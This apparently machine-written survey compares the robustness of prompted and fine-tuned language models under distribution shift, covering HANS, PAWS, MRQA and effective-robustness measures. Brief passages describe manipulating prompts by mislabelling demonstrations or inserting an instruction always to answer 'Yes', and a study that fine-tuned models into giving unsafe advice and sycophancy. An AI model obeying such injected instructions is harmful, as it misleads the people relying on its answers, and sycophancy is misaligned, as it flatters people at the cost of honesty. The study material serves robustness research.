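# Robustness of Prompted and Fine-Tuned Language Models Under Distribution Shift and Attack

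## Prompting, fine-tuning and the tests on which models fail

A language model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict words across a very large body of text. A developer has two main ways to get it to do a particular job, such as sorting customer reviews or answering questions about a document. In-context learning (ICL) puts instructions or a few solved examples into the model's input without changing the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on solved examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Either method can do well on test data that resemble the examples, but scores usually drop on data from other sources, sometimes to chance or below. Keeping performance under such a change is called robustness, and researchers have disagreed since about 2020 over which method makes models more robust.

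Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Take this pair:

> Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
> Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The hypothesis does not follow from the premise, because the money went the other way. But every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model that only checks for shared words will get the pair wrong.

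*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a set of 433,000 sentence pairs that became a standard training set for natural language inference (NLI). Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that could be true or false (neutral). Developers of current models seldom train for NLI as a goal in itself. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that they now use it mostly to judge performance and hallucination, and that results on particular NLI datasets have become scarce. Much of the argument therefore still relies on experiments from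 2019 to 2024.

### Setting a model to a task

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) pretrained a Google model of the same name by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a corpus of books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, and training the network to fill them in from the text on both sides. OpenAI's GPT-3 was instead trained to predict what comes next using only the text to the left. Neither procedure teaches entailment directly, but a freshly pretrained model will already favour some answers over others on the example of the actor and the judge. This tendency is its pretraining prior.

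Zero-shot prompting relies on that prior and an instruction. The developer gives the model the two sentences, asks whether the second follows from the first, and requests "Yes" or "No". *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses this kind of prompt. The developer can score the answer by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

Few-shot prompting adds demonstrations, which are labelled examples in the same format. For our item, a demonstration might be the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", the same hypothesis as before, and the answer "Yes". The test pair follows, with its answer left blank. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its input window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The term "in-context learning" covers prompting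 with and without demonstrations, because the weights stay fixed in both. "Learning" may be the wrong word, since the model might be recognising a task from pretraining rather than picking up a new one from the prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this question open.

Fine-tuning in its older form attaches a new output layer. BERT takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a special marker in front, and the network turns that marker into a vector C, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of the model. A new matrix W, with one row per label, converts C into three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

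> p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Training then adjusts W and all 110 million pretrained weights to raise the probability of the correct label. The labels are only row numbers, and W starts from random values. Nothing connects row 1 with the English word "entailment", so the model must learn from the training examples alone what each row stands for.

Pattern-based fine-tuning does away with the new layer. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, defined its two ingredients. A pattern P rewrites the input x as a piece of text with a gap, and a verbalizer v assigns each label l a word that could fill it. If M(w | z) is the score that the language model gives to word w in the gap of text z, the score of a label is

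> s(l | x) = M(v(l) | P(x))

and a softmax over the labels again yields probabilities. One pattern that Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, give as an illustration turns our item into "The actor was paid by the judge. Question: The actor paid the judge. Yes or No?" The answer word for entailment is "Yes" and the one for non-entailment is "No". Training adjusts the weights until "No" becomes the likelier continuation here.

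The rewording helps most when examples are few. With 100 labelled MNLI pairs, Schick and Schütze's method reached 74.7% accuracy on test data from the training genres, compared with 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. With 1,000 pairs, the scores were 85.3% and 73.1%. Their method also combined several patterns and used unlabelled text, so the rewording accounts for only part of the gain. Mosbach and colleagues cite later work in which the advantage disappears once training examples are plentiful.

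Pattern-based fine-tuning is also useful for studying robustness because a researcher can give a prompted model and a fine-tuned one the same pretrained weights, examples, pattern and answer words. Any remaining difference must come from whether the weights were changed. Such a size-matched comparison is much harder when one model has a new output layer that the other lacks.

### What can change between the examples and the test

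Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training examples or demonstrations, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, express the OOD case as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. This inequality covers both changes of topic and examples designed to make models fail, and a method that handles one may not handle the other.

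Domain shift is a change in where the text comes from, with no intent to mislead. The usual cases come from question answering. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text from the passage. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, took their examples from SQuAD and tested models on 15 other datasets, whose sources include Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, medical articles and school exams. Almost all of the more than 350 models scored lower on these datasets than on SQuAD.

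Many of those datasets come from MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering), a competition for which Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 question-answering datasets to one format. Teams trained on six of them and were tested on the other twelve. The datasets differ in their passages, in who wrote the questions, and in whether the question writers could see the passage. Questions written with the passage in view are likely to follow its wording more closely, and a model can exploit that. The winning system averaged an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, of 72.5 on the twelve unseen datasets, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT baseline.

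A change of domain can also have little effect on accuracy. Only five of MNLI's ten genres appear in its training data, and the larger BERT scored 86.7% on those five and 85.9% on the others. The same crowdsourcing procedure produced both halves, so any habits of the crowdworkers carried over to both. A large drop does not prove that a model is fragile, because the new data may be harder. Effective robustness is meant to account for this by comparing a model with the trend set by other models.

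Challenge sets test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training examples but not in general. Their makers write items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Du and colleagues describe several shortcuts, such as answering "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears. HANS and PAWS, both from 2019, are the challenge sets that appear most often in comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning.

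Altered inputs are ordinary test items that have been changed, for example by misspelling "paid" in our premise, rewording it as "The judge paid the actor", or adding an irrelevant sentence. The right answer is still "No" in each case, so a change in the model's answer is an error, whatever shortcut caused it. Two related tests are AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarially altered items, and contrast sets, which use small edits that usually do change the right answer.

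Tests with manipulated prompts change the text around the test item but not the item itself. An attacker could mislabel the demonstrations or insert an instruction always to answer "Yes". Even without an attacker, ICL is highly sensitive to the format and order of its inputs, as Mosbach and colleagues note. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* examines, among other questions, how the label of a single demonstration affects performance. A fine-tuned model that runs without demonstrations can't be attacked through them but is vulnerable through its training data, so the two methods face somewhat different threats on this kind of test.

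### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent heuristic, any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a subordinate clause. Each of the last two is a special case of the one before. Half of their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of pairs on which the heuristics fail.

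| Heuristic | Pair it gets right | Pair it gets wrong | MNLI training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
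| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

The last column gives the reason for the suspicion. Pairs to which any of the heuristics applies make up less than 1% of the MNLI training set, and far more of them support the heuristics than contradict them. (Each row includes the cases in the rows below it.) The 261 contrary cases are weak evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks. A model could learn a separate rule about "not" for those cases and keep the heuristic for everything else.

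McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS sentences from templates. One subsequence template, "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", produces the pair "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails. Each template yields 1,000 pairs, for 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. All the nouns can plausibly perform or undergo the actions, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it sounds absurd. Lexical overlap pairs exclude cases that fall under the narrower subsequence and constituent heuristics, and subsequence pairs exclude constituents.

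HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and exactly half of the pairs carry each. A model's "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. A model that always follows the heuristics answers "entailment" every time, so it gets all of one half right and all of the other wrong. Its overall score is 50%, the same as guessing. Separate scores for the two halves distinguish these cases, and researchers still report them. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats accuracy on the non-entailment half as the key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics.

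McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. Decomposable Attention (DA) does not use word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN uses a parse tree. The fourth model was the smaller BERT. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
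|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models behaved almost exactly as the heuristics predict. BERT did best, but its six HANS figures average only about 55%. Its accuracy on lexical overlap was 16% overall and varied widely between templates. BERT got 39% of the items with conjunctions right ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"). On passives of the kind discussed above, it always answered entailment, whether or not that was correct.

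The difficulty of the sentences does not fully explain why models fail on HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, while the same population averaged 92% on MNLI, so HANS is certainly harder. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both labels, with 75% correct on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. Three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failures on HANS mostly to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT's score rose to 100% in all six columns and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. But when they withheld some templates from the added data in a follow-up, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives if it had seen only non-entailed ones, and vice versa. It had apparently learned another shortcut, attaching a label to the passive construction.

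The original scores also come from one small model and one training recipe. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* uses the usual three passes over the training data for comparability, but reports that training for more than ten significantly improves BERT's HANS performance. Du and colleagues cite an accuracy gain of around 20% from replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a model with a revised pretraining procedure. The 2019 HANS results showed that fine-tuning on MNLI can leave a model almost wholly dependent on shortcuts, but not that it must, and they included no prompted models.

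### PAWS

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) applies a similar idea to the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training data are the Quora Question Pairs (QQP), some 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) observed in *PAWS* that when the two questions in a QQP pair contain exactly the same words, they are paraphrases about 80% of the time. To remove this correlation, they swapped words within real sentences, kept the results that a language model rated as natural, and had five people judge each pair. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

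BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of those pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. BERT's score is close to the 31% it would get by relying on word overlap alone and calling every pair a paraphrase. As with HANS, training on similar examples helped, with about 12,000 PAWS pairs raising the score to 85%.

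### Three positions

Researchers hold three positions on whether prompting is more robust than fine-tuning. The first is that prompting is more robust, because a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can fit their accidental regularities. Brown and colleagues argued this in 2020, and Awadalla and colleagues supported it with results from question answering. Mosbach and colleagues defend a second position, that the two methods generalise about equally well when the same model gets the same examples, and that earlier comparisons had mostly set very large prompted models against small fine-tuned ones. The third position attributes prompting's robustness to pretraining. On this view, the decisive question is what pretraining must include for a model's in-context learning to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025)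 addresses this question.

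## How robustness is measured

Supporters of the three positions don't all measure robustness the same way, and the choice of measure can affect which method looks better. The usual measures are the score on shifted data, the drop from the in-distribution score to the shifted score, and effective robustness, which compares a model with the trend across other models.

### Scores and gaps

The OOD score is the simplest measure: accuracy, or F1 in question answering, on the shifted data. For a developer choosing a model for such data, it is also the one that matters most. But a high OOD score may only mean that the model is good at the task in general. The robustness gap tries to remove general ability by subtraction:

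> gap(f) = acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)

Here f is the model, and acc_ID and acc_OOD are its in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes both the OOD score and the gap between the two scores in its metrics for OOD generalisation.

The OOD score and the drop from the in-distribution score can rank models differently. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD score, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14.

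A real comparison of prompting with fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an explicit grammar, because researchers can compute the distance between two of them. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning (ICL) on new strings from the language used in the examples. On five other languages at increasing distances, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the nearest one. Fine-tuning therefore has the larger gap between its results on the original language and on the others, but switching to ICL would not improve results on the others.

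A gap can also have causes other than the shift. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split it into three parts. Let S be the old test set, a sample from a source D, and S′ the new one, a sample from D′. If A is the model's score, then

> A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is positive if developers have tuned their models to the old test set over years of use, the middle one is the effect of changing the source, and the last is sampling error. To isolate the effect of the source, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's crowdsourcing procedure on new Wikipedia articles and three other kinds of text. They ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. On Wikipedia, the new scores differed from the old by only 1.5 F1 points on average, so tuning to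 the old test set had little effect. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

To test whether the new questions were harder, members of the team practised on 500 SQuAD examples each and then answered about 1,000 questions from every test set. Their scores fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so difficulty probably accounts for only a small part of the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon.

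A model that has learned nothing can also have a small gap. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% on any balanced test set, so it has no gap. Some of the prompted models in Mosbach and colleagues' comparison scored close to this level.

A model can fail on one label without its average OOD score showing it, as the 2019 HANS results showed. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 59.3% on HANS for the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models, after fine-tuning on 128 MNLI examples. A model could get that average by scoring 59.3% on each label, or by scoring 100% on entailment and 18.6% on non-entailment.

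### Effective robustness

The idea of comparing models with a trend came from a regularity in results like those on SQuAD. Scores on the old test set predicted scores on the new ones so well that a straight line captured most of the relationship. On the Amazon questions, each extra F1 point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points. Taori and colleagues found similar lines for 204 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted the line to the 78 models that had no special robustness training or extra data, and defined the effective robustness ρ of any model as its height above that line:

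> ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The function β(x) gives the OOD score that one would expect from an ordinary model with in-distribution score x. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

> β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)
> logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To find w and b, a researcher converts both scores of every baseline model to logits and fits a straight line to the points. The researcher then uses the line to predict a logit for a new model from the logit of its in-distribution score, and converts the prediction back to a percentage with expit, the inverse of logit.

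The transform is necessary because a straight line fitted to raw scores can predict values below 0 or above 100%. One of the weaker SQuAD models scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on the Amazon questions. A line through that point with a slope of 1.36 would give a negative Amazon score to any model below about 36 on SQuAD. The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% is a step of only 0.20. Miller and colleagues used the probit, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, and has nearly the same shape as the logit. On the Amazon questions, the probit raised R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, from 0.89 to 0.94.

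In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the search to more than 3,000 models and a range of image tasks. On many of the shifts, changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it.

They also gave a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and that the inputs scatter around the point yμ with Gaussian noise of size σ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Let the shift replace μ with aμ + kΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with cσ. Substituting gives

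> Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (k/(cσ)) · θ·Δ

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is nearly zero. Every classifier then lies close to one line with slope a/c.

The argument works only if Δ does not depend on the models. If someone chooses the shift based on the models' weaknesses, the relationship can be far from linear, and if the pretraining data contain information about the shift, a pretrained model can perform above the line. Both exceptions matter for language models because researchers often test them on challenge sets and pretrain them on a great deal of text from other domains.

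### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a researcher fits the baseline to fine-tuned question-answering models and obtains

> logit(OOD) = 0.8 · logit(ID) − 0.9

A fine-tuned model on this line scores 90% in-distribution. The logit of 0.9 is 2.197, so the predicted OOD logit is 0.8 × 2.197 − 0.9 = 0.858, or a score of 70.2%. A prompted model scores 75% in-distribution and 65% OOD. Its predicted OOD logit is 0.8 × 1.099 − 0.9 = −0.021, or a score of 49.5%, so its actual score is 15.5 points higher than predicted. The table also includes a much weaker prompted model. Scores are in per cent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

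| Model | ID score | OOD score | OOD score predicted by the line | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 90 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Prompted | 75 | 65 | 49.5 | 10 | 15.5 |
| Weak prompted | 30 | 27 | 17.1 | 3 | 9.9 |

A different model comes first on each measure. The fine-tuned model has the best OOD score, the weak prompted model has the smallest gap, and the stronger prompted model has the highest effective robustness. Without the weak model, the remaining prompted model does better on both the gap and effective robustness, even though the fine-tuned model scores 5.2 points higher on the shifted data. A developer choosing between these two should take the fine-tuned one.

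Effective robustness is more informative for a researcher who wants to know what could be achieved later. If someone could raise the prompted model to 90% in-distribution accuracy and keep it well above the line, it would overtake the fine-tuned model, but the measure doesn't guarantee that this is possible. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) stress in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that effective robustness is distinct from OOD accuracy and that an ideal model is high in both.

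For this reason, Taori and colleagues also proposed relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f), which is the change in OOD score when an intervention turns model f into f′. On one test with video frames, image models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The training had put them above the line while making them worse on the shifted data. In the invented example, replacing the fine-tuned model with the stronger prompted one gives a relative robustness of −5.2.

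### Where the line misleads

A model's effective robustness depends on which models the baseline is fitted to. Awadalla and colleagues fitted theirs to fully fine-tuned models, so by construction those models as a group have an effective robustness of about zero. A line fitted to the prompted models would instead have put the prompted models at about zero and the fine-tuned models below zero. In the example, changing the constant from −0.9 to −0.5 reduces the stronger prompted model's advantage over the baseline from 15.5 points to 5.6 and puts the fine-tuned model 7.7 points below the baseline.

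The line is also unreliable outside the range of the baseline models. Suppose the same invented line had been fitted to strong models on a yes-or-no task. A model that guesses would score 50% on both test sets, but the line predicts 28.9% on the shifted one, so the model would be credited with 21.1 points of effective robustness. The logit scale keeps predictions between 0 and 100% but does not account for chance level. This matters for two-label NLI, and much less for ImageNet, which has many classes, or for questions with free-text answers.

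For some shifts, there is no usable line. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy at spotting tumours in tissue images scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 were near chance there, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. HANS and PAWS were also built around known weaknesses, so assuming a straight line on those test sets would be risky.

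Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make OOD accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, and that shortcuts can contribute to this. For language tasks, *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes linear, piecewise linear and V-shaped relationships between the two accuracies on the BOSS benchmark, depending on the task, model size and training length.

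*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the method partial support in language models, using how often a model shows a behaviour rather than its accuracy. They fine-tuned five open models on, for example, unsafe medical advice and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as home repairs. On probit axes, one line per pair of subjects fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9 in each of 14 pairs. But when they left out one model and predicted its behaviour from the others, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In one pair, one model had a slope of 0.16 while the other four ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A line that closely fits the baseline models can therefore predict another model's behaviour poorly.

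Boglioni and colleagues raise a different problem, that effective robustness on one test set may be a poor guide to effective robustness on another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2, another open model family, on one NLI dataset and tested them at intervals during training on seven others. For each dataset, they took the actual score minus the score predicted from in-distribution performance, much as in the formula for ρ, but with a baseline drawn from the model's own course of training. They then checked whether these differences rose and fell together, as they should if robustness were a single general trait. The differences were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively for others, and the same pair could give opposite results in different models. One OPT model trained on SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, about chance.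 These runs used at most 128 training examples, so the pattern may differ with full fine-tuning. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any general claim about robustness that relies on HANS or PAWS alone.

### What counts as in-distribution

The formula for ρ uses an in-distribution score, which a prompted model may not have in the ordinary sense. Awadalla and colleagues treat SQuAD as in-distribution for every model, including zero-shot models that received no SQuAD examples. For a zero-shot model, SQuAD is an unfamiliar dataset like the others, so there is no obvious reason to expect a higher score on it.

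Miller and colleagues met the same difficulty with images in 2021. They tested ImageNet classifiers, without further training, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and on a later reproduction of it. These zero-shot models followed a separate trend. They still scored lower on the reproduction, but the drop was smaller than the usual trend predicts. Miller and colleagues interpreted this to mean that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the reproduction being harder. A zero-shot model avoids the first part, so its high effective robustness may show only that it never specialised in the reference dataset.

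Shi and colleagues demonstrated how far the choice of reference can distort the results. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used the same OOD test set for both. With ImageNet as the in-distribution test, the YFCC models appeared more robust. With a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models did. Each group looked better when the reference data were foreign to it, because it scored lower on them and the predicted OOD score fell accordingly. Their remedy was to predict the OOD score from both in-distribution scores, x and y, at once:

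> β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Most of the apparent advantage then disappeared. Average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for the YFCC models, and from 5.96 to zero for models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images.

A similar bias could favour prompting in comparisons based on SQuAD. A fine-tuned model learns SQuAD's conventions, such as how long an answer should be, while a zero-shot model may lose F1 for a correct answer of the wrong length. This would lower the zero-shot model's reference score, and so the OOD score that the line predicts for it. But the model would also lose points for answer length on many of the other datasets, so the size of the bias is hard to guess.

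Shi and colleagues' correction can't resolve the problem for most language models, because it requires full knowledge of the training data, which many developers keep private. Shi and colleagues also left extending it to language for future work. A size-matched comparison avoids much of the difficulty because it compares the two versions of the model directly on each test set, without a line fitted to other models.

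## The case that prompted models are more robust

The argument for prompting starts from how each method uses its examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training answers more likely, so it strengthens any feature that predicts those answers, including features that predict them only in that dataset. In MNLI, far more pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic than contradict it, so a model can lower its training error by adopting the heuristic. A prompt with sixteen demonstrations picked at random from MNLI would usually include no pair of either kind, and prompting does not change the weights.

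In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) expected prompted models to degrade less under distribution shift because prompting leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged. Brown and colleagues had made a version of this argument when they introduced GPT-3.

The argument allows that prompted models could also use shortcuts, which they may have learned in pretraining or picked up from the demonstrations. But if the argument is right, prompted models' performance should drop less than fine-tuned models' when the data change, and fine-tuning on more examples from a single source should make the fine-tuned models' drop larger. The source of the demonstrations should also matter little if they mainly tell the model which task to do.

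### Question answering

Awadalla and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets, using models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. For standard fine-tuning, they added an output layer that marks the answer in the passage. For pattern-based fine-tuning, they trained the model to write out the answer. For in-context learning, they placed one or four random SQuAD examples before the test question. The zero-shot models received only the passage and the question.

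| Method | What training changes | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a new output layer | All weights | About zero, by construction |
| The same on 16 to 1,024 examples | All weights | About the same as full fine-tuning |
| Pattern-based fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples | All weights, with no new layer | Higher |
| ICL and zero-shot prompting | Nothing | Highest |

The prompted models lay well above the trend for fully fine-tuned models, but they did not lead in raw scores. The fine-tuned model with the highest SQuAD score did about as well as the best ICL model on the other 15 datasets and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues therefore list improving ICL's in-distribution performance as a direction for future work.

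Their experiment on the amount of training fits the argument well. They fine-tuned two GPT-style models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples without adding a layer. As the number of examples rose, the models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. Differences in pretraining can't explain this decline, because each model started from the same weights every time. The OOD scores may still have risen, since effective robustness also declines when they rise more slowly than the trend predicts. This could happen if a model were learning how long SQuAD answers usually are.

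Other results count against the simple argument that robustness depends on how many weights stay frozen. Awadalla and colleagues tried adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA, which train a small number of weights and freeze the rest. The resulting models were about as robust as models with every weight trained. Adding a new output layer made more difference. Models with a new layer stayed near the trend for full fine-tuning even when they had seen only a few examples, while pattern-based fine-tuning on equally few examples put models above it. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that a model keeps some of its zero-shot robustness when it generates the answer with its existing weights.

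They also tried RXF and FreeLB, two existing adversarial training methods meant to improve robustness, and saw no noticeable benefit. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, larger models were not clearly more robust than smaller ones. This only partly answers the objection that the prompted models may have been more robust because they were larger, since the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters and the largest prompted model had 175 billion.

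Three of the 15 datasets departed from the overall pattern. On new questions about Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD, all the models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so no model had much robustness to gain. On DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results, most prompted models had no advantage, and only the two largest, GPT-J and OPT-175B, did better than the rest. This may be partly because the ICL runs cut each test passage to 200 tokens, which could have removed the answer from a long page of search results.

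Awadalla and colleagues trained most of their fine-tuned models only once. When they trained RoBERTa six times with different random settings, its average effective robustness hardly changed, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. A bigger limitation is that every adapted model learned from a single Wikipedia-based dataset, SQuAD. A broader training set might have produced more robust fine-tuned models.

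### GPT-3 on new domains and challenge sets

Si and colleagues tested the argument on domain shifts and challenge sets. They prompted code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model in the GPT-3 line, with eight demonstrations from the MRQA source datasets or 16 from QQP or MNLI, and compared it with much smaller models fine-tuned on the same datasets. Scores are F1 for MRQA and accuracy for the rest.

| Source of examples → shifted test | Model | Source score | Shifted score | Gap |
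|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA source → MRQA target | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 62.1 | 19.5 |
| | GPT-3, prompted | 79.8 | 77.2 | 2.6 |
| QQP → PAWS | BERT, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| | GPT-3, prompted | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| MNLI → HANS | BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 |
| | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 |
| | GPT-3, prompted | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |

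On MRQA, GPT-3 had both the higher OOD score and the smaller gap. Its lead over RoBERTa was largest on school science questions (84.8 against 59.0), medical articles (86.2 against 64.1) and English exams (69.0 against 47.6). It was only two points ahead on questions generated from a knowledge base. But this RoBERTa had just 123 million parameters, and stronger models came closer to GPT-3. Google's T5 averaged 69.7 on the six target datasets after fine-tuning on SQuAD alone, and 71.7 with prompt tuning, which trains a short prefix without changing the model's weights. GPT-3's average was 15.1 points above RoBERTa's but only 5.5 above the prompt-tuned T5's. On DROP, the fine-tuned T5 beat GPT-3 by 68.9 to 67.7.

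Si and colleagues then replaced the source demonstrations with eight from the training set of each target dataset. GPT-3's reported average stayed at 77.2, although the six scores with source demonstrations average 77.9, a small difference. They think this is probably because demonstrations mainly specify the task and provide little information about the kind of text that will follow. If demonstrations from the target data don't raise the score, GPT-3's remaining 2.6-point gap probably comes from harder target questions rather than any mismatch with the prompt.

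The methods differed most on PAWS, by over 33 points. The fine-tuned models scored far below the roughly 69% that always answering "not a paraphrase" would earn on the original Quora pairs. If the test set had a similar share of non-paraphrases, GPT-3's 73.7% would be less than five points above that level. Such a score would be better evidence that GPT-3 avoided the word-overlap shortcut than that it understood the sentences.

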